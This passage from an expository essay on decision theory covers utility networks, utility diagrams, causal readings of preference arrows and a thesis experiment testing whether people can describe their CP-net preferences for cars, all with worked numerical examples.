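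Abbas's survey contains a formula for the value of a peanut butter and jelly sandwich that behaves in this way. It multiplies together terms for the bread, the peanut butter and the jelly, so a sandwich with no bread is worth nothing however good the filling is. Bread of half the ideal thickness reduces the value by a quarter. The following utilities, which are not Abbas's, have the same property:

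| | No filling | Thin filling | Ideal filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bread | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thin bread | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Ideal bread | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

This table has the form of a joint cumulative probability distribution, which gives the probability that two quantities are both at or below certain levels. It rises from 0 to 1 and is 0 whenever either quantity is below its range. The marginal utility of thin bread is 0.4, the value in the last column, because setting a variable to its maximum removes it from a cumulative distribution. Conditional utility is joint utility divided by marginal utility, so thin filling has utility 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 given thin bread, and 0.5 given ideal bread. The ordinary Bayes' rule then gives the utility of thin bread given thin filling as 0.75 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.6, which equals the direct ratio 0.3/0.5.

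The table matches a probability distribution exactly only if its increases are also non-negative. Here they are 0.3 for having at least thin bread and thin filling, 0.1 more if the filling is ideal, 0.2 more if the bread is ideal, and 1 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.4 more if both are ideal. They sum to 1, so they could be the weights of four of Shoham's utility factors. If the entries of 0.4 and 0.5 were both 0.7, the last increase would be −0.1 and the match would fail, although a sandwich without bread would still be worthless.

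In this class, the agent's preferences set the zero of utility at the common value of every outcome in which something essential is missing, so ratios of utilities don't depend on an arbitrary choice of zero. When the conditional utilities don't vary, the utility function is a product of one curve for each attribute, which greatly reduces what has to be assessed. But requiring all outcomes that lack something essential to have the same value is very restrictive. The requirement suits cases in which every attribute is necessary, but health and wealth don't meet it, since a sick, rich agent is better off than a sick, poor one.

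### Utility diagrams

Abbas's other graphical method applies more widely. It measures how far a value takes the agent from a low reference value towards a high one. Leonelli and Smith prefer this measure to La Mura and Shoham's ratios.

Suppose we add a middle level of wealth, "comfortable", to the health and wealth table. A healthy agent has utility 2 when poor, 3.2 when comfortable and 5 when wealthy. For a sick agent, the utilities are 0, 0.8 and 1. Being comfortable is then 0.4 of the way from poor to wealthy in health, since (3.2 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 0.4, and 0.8 of the way in sickness. The 0.4 means that a healthy agent is indifferent between being comfortable for certain and taking a 0.4 chance of wealth with a 0.6 chance of poverty.

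We can therefore replace the middle levels of each attribute in turn with gambles between its low and high values, until only the corner outcomes remain, in which every attribute has its low or high value. *The Multiattribute Utility Tree* arranges these gambles as a tree, with each attribute conditional on the low and high values of those before it. The analyst can change the order of the attributes to suit the person answering and check whether the answers are consistent.

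A utility diagram shows which conditions each curve depends on. It has an arrow from one attribute to another unless the second is utility independent of the first with all the others fixed. In the example, health affects how the agent regards gambles on wealth, so an arrow runs from health to wealth. Arrows may run in both directions between two attributes. Leonelli and Smith call a diagram without cycles directional, and they show that for some order of its attributes we can write the whole utility function in terms of corner utilities and curves for single attributes.

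Their example has five attributes. The first has arrows to all the others, and the second also has an arrow to the fourth. Each attribute needs one curve for every combination of its parents' low and high values, so the total is 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 11 curves. The utilities of the 32 corner outcomes are also needed. With 100 levels per attribute, this takes about 1,100 numbers instead of ten billion.

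For yes/no attributes, however, the diagrams don't reduce the number of utilities to assess. Every outcome is already a corner, so ten such attributes require 1,024 utilities even if the diagram has no arrows. A missing arrow means only that a curve keeps its shape, and any interaction among the corners may remain, whereas a missing link in the additive methods removes interactions between attributes.

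Another limit is that Leonelli and Smith assume the agent prefers each attribute's high value to its low value whatever else is true. The umbrella example and the choice between city and country both violate this assumption, because circumstances reverse the agent's preference. CUI networks can handle the city or country case by treating location as the attribute that transforms the rest.

### Directed expected utility networks

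Leonelli and Smith combine a directional utility diagram with a Bayesian network over the same attributes, using solid arrows for probability and dashed arrows for utility. They wanted to help local authorities assess policies on food poverty. An earlier study had assumed that utilities add up, but discussions with the people involved showed that this was far from ideal. The available software could not calculate expected utilities under weaker assumptions.

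Expected utility can be calculated by working backwards through the network, averaging over one attribute at a time. Suppose the agent above has a 0.6 chance of being healthy. If healthy, the agent will be comfortable with probability 0.5 and wealthy with probability 0.3. If sick, the agent will be comfortable or poor with equal probability. The probabilities for wealth depend on health, so health has both a solid and a dashed arrow to wealth.

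We start with wealth. For a healthy agent, the average position between poor and wealthy is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5, which gives an expected utility of 2 + 0.5 × (5 − 2) = 3.5. For a sick agent, the average position is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which gives an expected utility of 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Averaging over health then gives 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 2.26. With more attributes, each step still averages only single-attribute curves, but the program can have to store many terms.

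To reduce that number, Leonelli and Smith give a faster algorithm that groups the attributes into a tree of clusters, like the join trees used for Bayesian networks. For some networks, the algorithm requires extra probability arrows, which make the clusters larger. Its main step is almost the same as in existing algorithms for influence diagrams, so programmers could adapt software written for additive utilities.

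Working backwards is possible only if the two sets of arrows are compatible. Leonelli and Smith therefore forbid a utility arrow from one attribute to another if a path of probability arrows leads from the second to the first. If health influences wealth in the Bayesian network, the utility diagram can't have an arrow from wealth to health. Modelling an agent whose attitude to gambles on health depends on wealth then requires the more general version they describe at the end of their paper, which allows utility arrows in both directions.

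## Do any of these arrows do the work of a causal arrow?

Leonelli and Smith's networks have two kinds of arrow. The solid arrow from health to wealth may stand for something that happens in the world, such as people losing their jobs because they are ill. The dashed arrow between the same two attributes means that a healthy agent and a sick one take different gambles for money, but it doesn't explain why.

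Causal arrows do more than record a dependence. The three kinds of utility arrow do the same four jobs unevenly:

| Job | Purpose | Conditional preference | Order of assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing parents | Yes for means, because asking why money matters leads to the bike. No for two ends that interact. | Partly. The person has to judge directly what would reverse a preference. | No. Every order gives a correct sum, and finding an economical one requires knowing the interactions already. |
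| Direction | Yes, but it comes from the person's purposes and not from the utilities. | Sometimes, when one attribute reverses the preference for another but not vice versa. | No. The modeller chooses it. |
| Explaining independence | Partly. The love of motorcycles affects money only through the bike, but two separate loves with no arrow between them are still dependent. | No. A missing arrow only restates that no reversal occurs. | No. Some missing arrows depend on the reference values. |
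| Keeping changes local | Perhaps. It depends on how people's tastes change. | Partly. Rankings in an acyclic network can change one at a time, but scores may not. | No. The same change may affect one table or several, depending on the order. |

Purpose does better than conditional preference in the first row because it gives people something other than the preferences to think about, such as what the bike is for. A diner drawing a CP-net, by contrast, has to ask whether a different main course would reverse the choice of wine, which is like asking the homeowner directly whether John's call is independent of earthquakes given the alarm.

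In the last row, the difficulty with scores arises in UCP-networks. In a causal network, we can replace any table with any other and the network stays valid. But when the diner's score for fish dropped from 5 to 1, the old graph became invalid, even though the wine table hadn't changed.

To compare the two orders of assessment, suppose that being wealthy but sick becomes worth 1.5 instead of 1, while the other three outcomes keep their utilities. If we assess health first, only the value of wealth in sickness changes. If we assess wealth first, two tables change, because wealth alone is now worth 1.5 and adding health to wealth is worth 3.5 instead of 4.

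### Where the direction comes from

The direction of Shoham's arrows, like that of Fire → Smoke, comes from outside the numbers. That alone is not an objection, but causal direction is useful because it lets us predict what happens when someone intervenes.

The direction of an arrow in a CP-net comes from the preferences, but it predicts little about how they will change. In the dinner example, the arrow runs from main course to wine because the 5 points for fish outweigh the 2 points for a match. If a match becomes worth 6 points to the diner, meat with red wine (6) is better than fish with red wine (5). The network then also needs an arrow from wine to main course, although the diner likes fish as much as before. The original direction depended on which desire was stronger, not on whether one gave rise to the other.

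### Learning about a desire and changing it

Seeing no smoke makes a fire less likely, but clearing the smoke does not put the fire out. If Shoham's arrows work like causal arrows, learning that someone lacks a desire should sometimes lead to different predictions than removing the desire would.

The direction of a teleological arrow makes no difference to any prediction if the following example generalizes. When we learn that the car owner takes no pleasure in British cars, we delete the Rolls-Royce factor and scale up the other weights. If he used to enjoy British cars and something put him off them, we would delete the same factor but could leave the other weights as they were. The two sets of weights differ only by a constant multiple, so they rank all lotteries in the same way.

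The argument assumes that removing a desire always means deleting factors, but interventions on probabilities move them instead. In the fire example, a fire with smoke has probability 0.09 and a fire without smoke has probability 0.01. Seeing no smoke deletes the 0.09, whereas clearing the smoke moves it to "fire without smoke", which then has probability 0.10, so a fire is as likely as before.

Satisfaction might move in a similar way. Suppose the motorcyclist stops caring about owning the bike but loves motorcycles as much as ever. We could delete the satisfactions of ownership, or we could assume that his love finds other outlets and move their weight to other satisfactions with the same purpose. With the illustrative weights used earlier, the results are:

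| Remaining satisfaction | Before | After deleting | After moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a race from a paid seat | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.15 |
| Talking about motorcycles with friends | 0.225 | 0.341 | 0.45 |
| Eating at a good restaurant | 0.090 | 0.136 | 0.10 |
| Walking in the park | 0.270 | 0.409 | 0.30 |

The two methods predict different choices. After deletion, he would still rather walk in the park than talk with his friends, but after moving, he would rather talk. To get the last column, we drop the bike's own table from the product and keep the others, as we did when the owner pressed the alarm's test button. The direction of the arrows can matter, because if they ran from money to the bike and from the bike to the love of motorcycles, the same rule would give 0.26 to talking and 0.31 to walking, and he would still choose the walk.

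It is unclear whether satisfaction moves like this. Total probability is fixed, so if a fire is prevented from producing smoke, the probability of fire with smoke moves to fire without smoke. But a man who loses interest in owning a bike may just enjoy life less, with no other source of satisfaction making up the loss. Shoham defines only conditioning, which corresponds to deletion.

Changing a basic desire tests the arrows in a different way. The love of motorcycles has no parents in the network, so deleting and moving give the same result, but the direction of the arrows affects how many numbers we have to revise. If everything he enjoys because of his love of motorcycles loses half its weight, the share of that love falls from 0.6 to 0.43, and the other four numbers in the chain stay the same. With the arrows reversed, all five numbers change.

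This seems to favour Shoham's direction because we assumed that the man's satisfactions fade together when they share a purpose. If he instead comes to dislike spending, so that everything that costs money loses half its weight, one number changes in the reversed network and all five change in Shoham's. Teleological arrows therefore keep changes local only if people's tastes for things that serve the same purpose tend to change together, which is a psychological claim that can't be proved mathematically.

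The difference between learning what a person wants and changing it is clearest when we're uncertain about their desires. Suppose a program estimates a 0.5 chance that a customer loves motorcycles. Customers who love them want the bike with probability 0.8 and, independently, the magazine with probability 0.8. For other customers, each probability is 0.1. If the program learns that this customer doesn't want the bike, the chance that he loves motorcycles falls to 0.18, and the chance that he wants the magazine falls from 0.45 to 0.23. But if a friend talked him out of the bike without affecting his other desires, the chance that he wants the magazine would stay at 0.45.

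Here the direction of the arrows matters just as it does for fire and smoke. But these arrows are ordinary causal links from one mental state to another, and the numbers are probabilities that he has a desire, not shares of his satisfaction. This reading fits Shoham's description of teleology as "mental causality", but it requires a Bayesian network about desires instead of a utility network.

It is also hard to know when someone has changed one desire and nothing else. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, describe the same problem for causes in general. Suppose we give a person a large sum of money and tell them it is stolen. If they don't care where money comes from, this affects their happiness only by making them feel wealthy. For most people, the theft also affects their happiness directly. So we need to know some of the causal structure before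 we can recognise a clean intervention. Similarly, a friend's crash might change only the motorcyclist's desire to own a bike, or it might put them off motorcycles altogether.

Heckerman and Shachter define causes relative to decisions. In their medical example, taking a drug is a cause of recovery with respect to a physician's recommendation if the recommendation can affect whether the patient recovers, but only does so when it changes whether the patient takes the drug. The same two variables can be causally related with respect to one decision and not another. Claims about desires would likewise have to specify the kind of change, such as a crash, boredom or a new hobby.

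### The case for having no counterpart

A defender of influence diagrams can say that utilities don't need a counterpart to causality, because ordinary causality is enough. The arrows between events can follow causes, while the arrows into the utility node only list what utility depends on. For the motorcyclist, arrows might run from working overtime to money, from money to the bike, from the bike to riding, and from riding to utility. If the dealer doubles the price, we change the probability table for the bike and leave the utility function alone. Beliefs about means, which caused trouble for teleology, are therefore kept in the probability tables, separate from the utility function.

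Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, give this view formal support. They start with an agent's preferences over interventions, such as setting an interest rate, including conditional ones of the form "if this is true, do A, otherwise do B". If the preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can represent them with a causal model, a probability distribution over background conditions that the model doesn't explain, and a utility function over complete outcomes. The agent prefers the intervention with the higher expected utility:

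expected utility of A = the sum, over all background conditions c, of p(c) × u(the outcome of A in c)

All the arrows belong to the causal model, and the utility function needs no structure of its own. The approach can also recover the direction of causal arrows from preferences. Suppose a homeowner with a smoky fire dislikes both the fire and the smoke. She is indifferent between putting out the fire and putting it out while also removing the smoke. Because she dislikes smoke, her indifference shows that she expects it to go once the fire is out. But she prefers doing both to removing only the smoke, which shows that she doesn't expect removing the smoke to put out the fire. Halpern and Piermont work out when preferences determine a unique causal model, and they note that their axioms let a modeller test whether an agent's choices fit any causal model.

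On this view, purpose follows from causality and utility together. The motorcyclist wants money for the sake of the bike because he values riding and believes that money will get him the bike and the bike will let him ride. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) develops a similar idea formally. It defines the outcomes an agent intends to cause as those that give it reasons to choose its policy. *A logic for instrumental obligation* (2025) also builds on causal models.

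An ordinary influence diagram does not always show causes correctly. Heckerman and Shachter give the example of a bet on a fair coin. The chance of winning is 1/2 whichever side we choose, so the diagram needs no arrow from the bet to the result. Yet however the coin lands, the other bet would have given the opposite result. They therefore propose a stricter "canonical form". According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), this form requires everything that a decision affects to be its descendant in the graph, and each descendant to be a deterministic function of its parents. The stricter form corrects how the diagram represents causes, but it adds no arrows between desires.

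The more serious objection is that influence diagrams leave the structure of the utility function unexplained. Bacchus and Grove noted that two earlier methods for solving such diagrams started from an additive utility function with no account of where the decomposition came from. In the health and wealth table, lowering the top entry from 5 to 3 removes the interaction between the two attributes, but the causes of health and wealth may be the same in both versions. A defender can sometimes trace an interaction to a further effect, such as being able to travel, but not if the agent values the combination for its own sake. The defender must then treat the structure as a basic fact about the agent, which is consistent but doesn't help a modeller find it.

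### Reasons as another candidate

Franz Dietrich and Christian List have proposed a model in which preferences change while something underneath them stays the same. In *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010), an agent's preferences depend on which properties of the alternatives currently matter to the agent. A stable "weighing relation" ranks combinations of properties. If M is the set of properties that matter now, then

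the agent weakly prefers x to y exactly when the properties in M that x has rank at least as high as the properties in M that y has

Their example is a choice between cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. The weighing relation ranks both properties first, then health alone, then sweetness alone, then neither. If both properties matter, the agent ranks the four cakes in that order. If only sweetness matters, the two sweet cakes tie for first, and if neither property matters, all four tie. The same weighing relation therefore determines four preference orders, one for each set of properties that could matter.

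Changing M, the set of properties that matter to the agent, is a natural model of an intervention on preferences. Two axioms limit how preferences can depend on M. First, the agent is indifferent between alternatives that share all the properties that matter. Second, if a new property starts to matter but neither of two alternatives has it, the agent's preference between them doesn't change. Dietrich and List prove that if the overlap of any two possible sets M is also possible, then the axioms hold exactly when one weighing relation generates all the agent's preferences.

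They also argue that learning can't explain every change of preference. An agent with fixed preferences who only gains information would always stick to earlier plans (dynamic consistency). But a man fighting alcoholism may stay out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside. This is evidence against treating utility as fixed, although a defender of influence diagrams could still use a different utility function for each state of mind.

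Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, give an example that separates their model from Shoham's. Three cars each have two of three properties: the Hummer is fast and big, the Beetle is fast and green, and the Hybrid is big and green. The agent's preferences depend on which properties matter:

| What matters | Ranking | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and size | Hummer, Beetle, Hybrid | Speed outranks size |
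| Size and greenness | Hybrid, Hummer, Beetle | Size outranks greenness |
| Speed and greenness | Beetle, Hybrid, Hummer | Greenness outranks speed |

Each ranking is consistent by itself, and the whole pattern satisfies both axioms, but the weighing relation is cyclic. Utility factors for speed, size and greenness can't produce such a cycle, because deleting one factor leaves the ratio between the other two unchanged. If speed outweighs size and size outweighs greenness, speed must outweigh greenness. Dietrich and List show that the cycle disappears if all three properties matter and the agent also ranks cars with only one of them or none.

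Reasons fill the other roles of a causal arrow less well. No arrows connect one reason to another, and the weighing relation allows any pattern of interactions. An additional axiom can rule out interactions but does not explain why they are absent.

Means such as money are a further problem. In Shoham's network, money matters if the person wants the bike or the painting, so {bike, money} and {painting, money} are both possible sets of reasons. Their intersection is {money}, which is not a possible set if the person never wants money for itself. The condition in Dietrich and List's theorem then fails, so the two axioms no longer guarantee a single weighing relation.

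Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, avoids this problem by distinguishing what an agent ultimately cares about from the facts that bear on it. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, but the walker ultimately cares about staying warm and dry. The rain affects whether carrying the umbrella will help with that, so it belongs with beliefs about the world and should not be among the properties that Dietrich and List's agent weighs. Money would be left out for the same reason. This brings the account of reasons closer to the influence-diagram view, since the reasons that connect means to ends now belong to the causal part of the model.

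Schwarz also points out that preferences may not show which property matters. If someone always gets coffee in a red cup and tea in a blue one, "being in a red cup" predicts a preference for coffee just as well as the taste does. We would have to change the cups to find out which property is the reason for the preference.

### What would settle the question

The most direct test would follow people as their tastes change. If Shoham's arrows are right, when someone's love of motorcycles fades, the bike and the magazine should lose value together, while museum visits should keep their value relative to the person's other pleasures. If the person loses interest only in the bike, the magazine should keep its value or gain some. If desires instead tend to fade together because the things desired all cost money or all take up weekends, the arrows point the wrong way or serve no purpose.

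Dietrich and List's model needs similar evidence. They acknowledge that the model could explain almost anything if they made no assumption about which properties can matter, which circumstances make them matter, or how the agent weighs them. For instance, if at most three yes/no properties can matter at once, the agent can sort alternatives into at most eight levels of preference.

An example from Dietrich and List shows how easily an unmeasured reason can protect the model from an apparent counterexample. A diner prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. Neither serves wine, yet once he starts to care whether dinner includes Bordeaux, he prefers the vegan restaurant. This seems to violate the second axiom. Dietrich and List reply that he must also have started to care whether the food is sophisticated. They may be right, but a test would need separate evidence of that second change.

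Any such test must also distinguish changes of belief from changes of desire. If people's final ends and their beliefs about causes predict all the changes in what they want, influence diagrams are enough. Dietrich and List describe a patient who used to care about rich food but, after gallstones, cares only whether food is healthy. He may have lost his taste for richness, or he may still like it as much but expect it to make him ill. We could find out by offering him a rich dish that he knows is harmless.

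## Can people describe the structure of their preferences?

Before using a utility network, someone has to draw it, and only the person whose preferences it represents can describe its structure directly. The researchers who proposed these networks mostly assumed that people could do this.

### What the theorists assumed

Bacchus and Grove expected judgments of utility independence to be natural and common. Such judgments are about what is relevant to what, and "people seem to be fairly good at this in general". But they thought it "probably unreasonable" to look directly for generalized additive independence, under which utility is a sum over overlapping groups of attributes. La Mura and Shoham described their own condition, that ratios of utilities stay constant, as "natural to elicit from people", because it requires only judgments of relevance and rough comparisons of size. Shoham said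 there was too little experience with utility factors to tell whether people would find them intuitive.

An arrow in a CP-net shows that one attribute can change a preference about another. According to *Learning Tree-Structured CP-nets with Local Search* (Allen, Siler and Goldsmith, 2017), computer scientists often similarly assume that they can explain CP-nets to a user, who will then write down the right one. Psychologists doubt that people can look into their own minds in this way.

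None of the theorists' claims rests on an experiment, and some of the judgments they have in mind are harder than others. To judge whether health and wealth are utility independent, when each has two values, a person only has to say whether money could ever make them prefer sickness, or sickness make them prefer poverty. To judge whether the ratio is constant, they have to say whether wealth multiplies their utility by the same factor in sickness and in health. A rough comparison could easily miss the difference between the factors of 2 and 4/3 in La Mura and Shoham's example. The factors also depend on where the zero of utility is, which most people have never had reason to consider.

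For small problems, Bacchus and Grove may have been too pessimistic about generalized additive independence. Suppose a host has three possible guests. Terms for pairs of guests are enough if the extra value of having Ann and Ben together is the same whether or not Carol comes. The host can judge whether this is so without thinking about lotteries. But a cook with ten starters, ten main courses and ten desserts who chooses one of each as a reference still faces a similar question for 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations. That is too many to go through, so here the pessimism seems right.

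### Fit, accuracy and stability

An experiment on preference structure could measure any of three things. *Fit* is whether a person's choices follow some network of a given kind. *Accuracy* is whether the network the person describes predicts their choices. *Stability* is whether they describe the same network when asked again.

Whether a model fits a person's choices, whether the person describes the same structure each time, and whether that description is correct are separate questions. A diner's choices might fit a CP-net perfectly even though the diner draws the wrong one. Someone else might draw the same network every week and be wrong each time. A model can also fit poorly even though the person understands their own preferences. If a patient takes different gambles on years of life depending on how healthy those years would be, utility independence between length and quality of life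 fails, but a patient who says "it depends on my health" has described the preference correctly.

A good fit can also mean very little. With two yes/no attributes, 16 of the 24 strict rankings fit a CP-net without cycles, so a person who ranked four dinners at random would pass two-thirds of the time. The test becomes hard to pass by chance only with more attributes and many more choices.

In *Beyond theory and data in preference modeling*, Allen, Chen and colleagues (2015) argued that researchers should test preference models in controlled experiments with people, and that psychologists should help design the experiments. Existing records of choices can mislead because researchers may introduce bias when they clean the data, mistake correlation for causality, or apply the data to a setting unlike the original. They designed an experiment to test whether people's preferences fit a particular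 mathematical model.

### Twelve people and twenty cars

Zitis (2018) tested accuracy in *Αναπαράσταση πραγματικών προτιμήσεων χρηστών σε δίκτυα προτιμήσεων υπό συνθήκη*, a Greek master's thesis on representing people's real preferences in CP-nets. He recruited twelve people through his workplace, nearly all of them men between 18 and 25, and chose cars as the subject because he expected the participants to have opinions about them.

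Each participant first drew a CP-net. The screen already showed eight features with two values each, such as open or closed roof, supercar or affordable, and black or red. The participants added arrows and filled in the rankings. For example, a participant who preferred red to black for a supercar but black to red for an affordable car would need an arrow from price to colour. Most participants saw a demonstration, and all received two pages of instructions with examples.

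They then chose between photographs of cars. Twenty cars make 190 pairs, and each pair appeared twice, with the positions of the two cars swapped. Zitis discarded a pair if the participant chose a different car the second time. For the rest, a program worked out whether the participant's network implied a preference and whether it matched the choice:

| Participant | Pairs discarded | Pairs kept | Network implies a preference | Matches the choice |
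|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 176 | 64 | 46 (72%) |
| 2 | 43 | 147 | 37 | 20 (54%) |
| 3 | 33 | 157 | 65 | 31 (48%) |
| 4 | 20 | 170 | 72 | 39 (54%) |
| 5 | 37 | 153 | 59 | 36 (61%) |
| 6 | 5 | 185 | 70 | 42 (60%) |
| 7 | 34 | 156 | 34 | 21 (62%) |
| 8 | 39 | 151 | 62 | 31 (50%) |
| 9 | 19 | 171 | 68 | 39 (57%) |
| 10 | 34 | 156 | 71 | 43 (61%) |
| 11 | 9 | 181 | 65 | 40 (62%) |
| 12 | 26 | 164 | 63 | 53 (84%) |
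| All | 313 | 1,967 | 730 | 441 (60%) |

The networks did somewhat better than chance. Ten of the twelve matched more than half of the relevant choices, one matched exactly half, and one matched fewer. If the networks were unrelated to the choices, a result this good would occur less than one time in a hundred. Still, most of the networks matched only 50% to 62% of the choices, and tossing a coin would match about 50%.

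For 63% of the pairs kept, the program could derive no preference. This is partly a property of CP-nets. Without arrows, a network ranks one car above another only if the first is at least as good in every feature. If two cars differ in four features, and each feature is equally likely to favour either car, the network can rank them one time in eight. Adding arrows settles some more pairs, but many remain undecided.

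The successful predictions were also mostly easy. In the 441 matching choices, the program needed an average of about two improving flips, and never more than five, to get from the rejected car to the chosen one. Each flip changes one feature, so the networks succeeded mainly with cars that differed in only one or two features.

### Why the networks missed

Careless answers can't explain all of the mismatches. Zitis had already discarded the pairs with conflicting answers, so a slip could remain only if the participant made it both times. Suppose participants choose the less preferred car with probability e, at most one half, on each showing, and that the two showings are independent. The probability of a conflict is then 2e(1 − e), and the probability of a repeated slip is e², which is at most half as large. With 313 conflicts, we would expect at most about 157 repeated slips. But 289 choices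 contradicted the networks, so at least 130 would need another explanation, even if every repeated slip fell among the pairs for which the networks made a prediction. Participants who remembered their first answer might repeat a slip more often than this. However, Participant 6 gave conflicting answers for only five pairs, and his network still contradicted 40% of the choices it covered.

The photographs better explain the mismatches between people's choices and their networks. A CP-net describes preferences with all else equal, but photographs of real cars also differ in make, shape and condition. A man who prefers red supercars to black ones might choose a particular black supercar because he likes the model. His choice would count against his network, even though he described his colour preference correctly. The mismatches therefore don't establish a clear limit on how well people can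 describe their preferences.

On the other hand, the screen listed each car's features above the photographs, which probably improved the match. Zitis intended the list to help participants think in terms of the networks they had drawn. Someone choosing a car in everyday life would have no such reminder.

The 60% also covers everything a participant said, including simple preferences such as an open roof over a closed one. To check whether the arrows were right, we would have to compare each network with a version with no arrows and only one ranking for each feature. If the simpler version predicted the choices equally well, the participant would have described his tastes correctly, but his description of how they depend on one another would not have improved the predictions.

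We would also have to test each network on the other participants' choices. If most young men like red supercars, one man's network may predict other men's choices as well as it predicts his, and its accuracy wouldn't then show that he knows much about his own preferences.

A more direct test would use pictures that differ in only one feature. The experimenter could show red and black versions of the same supercar, and of the same affordable car. A participant who drew an arrow from price to colour should prefer different colours in the two cases. This would avoid the problem with the photographs and test one arrow at a time.

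The drawing software may matter too. Zitis first tested an existing program himself and with five volunteers. With more than seven features, the screen became hard to read, and users could easily delete the whole network by accident. He wrote a simpler program for the experiment, but its users still had to translate their preferences into circles, arrows and tables, and some may have understood their preferences better than they could draw them.

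In an earlier thesis, which Zitis describes, Elena Papageorgiou tested how well CP-nets fit people's preferences by having an algorithm learn CP-nets from their choices. The algorithm did considerably worse with people's choices than with artificial ones that followed a CP-net. Participants didn't make the same choices when they took the test again, and the results improved when she used only their consistent answers. Some of the pictures also looked so alike that they may have confused people. Unstable choices would be hard for any model to predict, so the poor results don't show that people's preferences have the wrong form for a CP-net.

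### Asking twice

Allen and colleagues cite a study in which consumers ranked ten kinds of sushi and rated the same ten a few minutes later. In 68% of cases, the order implied by the ratings differed from the ranking. This figure is compatible with fairly stable preferences, because ten items make 45 pairs and a single reversed pair is enough for the two orders to differ. If each pair had an independent 2.5% chance of being reversed, about 68% of people would have at least one reversal. This calculation is only a rough guide, since real comparisons are not independent.

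Allen and colleagues also give reasons why people's choices may look inconsistent even when their self-knowledge is good. People might want variety, click on the wrong item, choose a meal that a guest will also enjoy, or have changed their minds. A person who orders salmon on Monday and tuna on Tuesday may be able to explain why.

The sushi study is about preferences between items, not the structure of those preferences. An experimenter could measure how stable the structure is by asking people to draw their networks again after a delay. Zitis had each participant draw one network, so his results don't show whether the structure is stable.

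Exact agreement between two drawings would be too strict a standard. In a 2016 conference tutorial on CP-nets, Allen, Goldsmith and Rossi count 12 possible networks for two yes/no features, 488 for three, 481,776 for four and about 4 × 10²¹ for six. With so many possibilities, even a person with excellent self-knowledge might change one detail. The three researchers suggest several ways to measure how far apart two sets of preferences are, including the number of edits that separate two networks and the number of outcomes the networks rank differently.

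A study that reported only one of these measures could make a person look either very unstable or fairly stable, depending on the measure. Suppose a man prefers supercars to affordable cars. On Monday he says he likes red supercars and black affordable cars, and on Friday he says he likes red for both. Monday's network has one arrow and Friday's has none, so the two networks disagree completely about structure. But they agree on the ranking of four of the six possible pairs of the four kinds of car. They disagree about whether a red or a black affordable car is better, and only Monday's network ranks a black supercar against a red affordable car.

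The order of the tasks could also affect the results. Zitis had people draw first and choose afterwards. The tutorial describes an experiment in which people made their choices first and then drew "a map of how you made your decisions", with sandwiches as the practice example. People who draw first may try to choose in line with their drawing, and people who draw afterwards may fit the drawing to the choices they remember. Either effect would make the network look more accurate than it would be for a separate set of choices.

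### Checking independence by interview

Decision analysts can turn the definitions of independence into interview questions, so they don't have to ask people to draw anything. Bacchus and Grove refer readers to Keeney and Raiffa's textbook for a long discussion of how natural it is to judge utility independence.

To test for utility independence, an analyst can ask a person to suppose they are healthy and say what probability of being wealthy, with poverty otherwise, would be as good as being comfortable for certain. The analyst then repeats the question for sickness. The agent used earlier to illustrate utility diagrams would answer 0.4 in health and 0.8 in sickness, so wealth is not utility independent of health. The analyst can thus work out the structure from the person's comparisons of a few concrete options.

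To test for additive independence, the analyst offers a person two gambles. One gives equal chances of being healthy and wealthy or sick and poor, and the other gives equal chances of being healthy but poor or wealthy but sick. If the person prefers either gamble, health and wealth interact in their preferences.

A complete check soon becomes impractical. If there are eight other yes/no attributes, a person has to judge the two gambles equally good for every combination of those attributes' values, which takes 2⁸ = 256 questions to justify leaving out one link. Ten attributes make 45 pairs, so checking every pair would take 11,520 questions, while the full utility function has only 1,022 free numbers. Many of the answers would follow from others, but 1,013 questions would remain after removing the redundant ones.

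An analyst therefore has to ask a few versions of the question, with the other attributes at very different values, and then ask whether anything could change the answer. Answering that last question requires the kind of judgment of relevance that Bacchus and Grove thought people make well. An interview makes the judgment more concrete and gives the person some examples to consider first, but still depends on it.

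Theorems can reduce the number of independence judgments people have to make. Justifying a sum or product of one-attribute terms for ten attributes requires 1,022 sets of attributes to each be utility independent of the rest, but Bacchus and Grove note that ten suitably chosen independences imply all the others. Each of the ten judgments then matters more, because one mistake can lead to a formula that is wrong for the whole utility function.

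The best defence of interviews is that an analyst can notice contradictions and ask about them. Participant 3's network contradicted 34 of his choices. An analyst could show him some of those pairs and ask whether the drawing was wrong, the choice was a mistake, or something else in the photograph mattered. The participant might then add a missing arrow or a ninth feature. Zitis's participants worked alone online after receiving instructions, so the results don't show what a skilled interviewer could achieve with the same people.

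If someone revises a network until it agrees with their choices, the agreement doesn't show that they understood their preferences at the start. The analyst should set some choices aside and test the revised network on them after the interview. Repeating the interview a few weeks later would show whether the revisions last.

Questions may also change the preferences they are meant to reveal. Allen and colleagues cite psychologists who found that people's reported preferences are often inconsistent with their choices, and that thinking about the reasons for a preference often leaves people less satisfied with what they choose. If so, an interview might produce a stable, consistent network that serves the person less well than their first reaction. Allen and colleagues turn to methods that learn from choices because they conclude that people can often use their preferences without understanding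 their form.

### Some mistakes matter more than others

An imperfect description of preferences can still be useful, because missing links usually do more harm than unnecessary ones. Suppose a person forgets that health and wealth interact, and the analyst assesses only the utilities of having neither (0), health alone (2) and wealth alone (1). Adding these gives 3 for having both, but the true value is 5. The person can then choose health alone for certain, worth 2, or an even chance of both or neither. The gamble is worth 2.5, but an analyst using the sum would value it at 1.5 and recommend the wrong option.

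An unnecessary link would add only one question. The analyst would directly assess the utility of having both linked items and find that it equalled the sum of their separate values, so there was no interaction. Similarly, if a traveller plans ten evenings and only neighbouring evenings interact, an unneeded link between the first and the last adds one number to the 18 already required.

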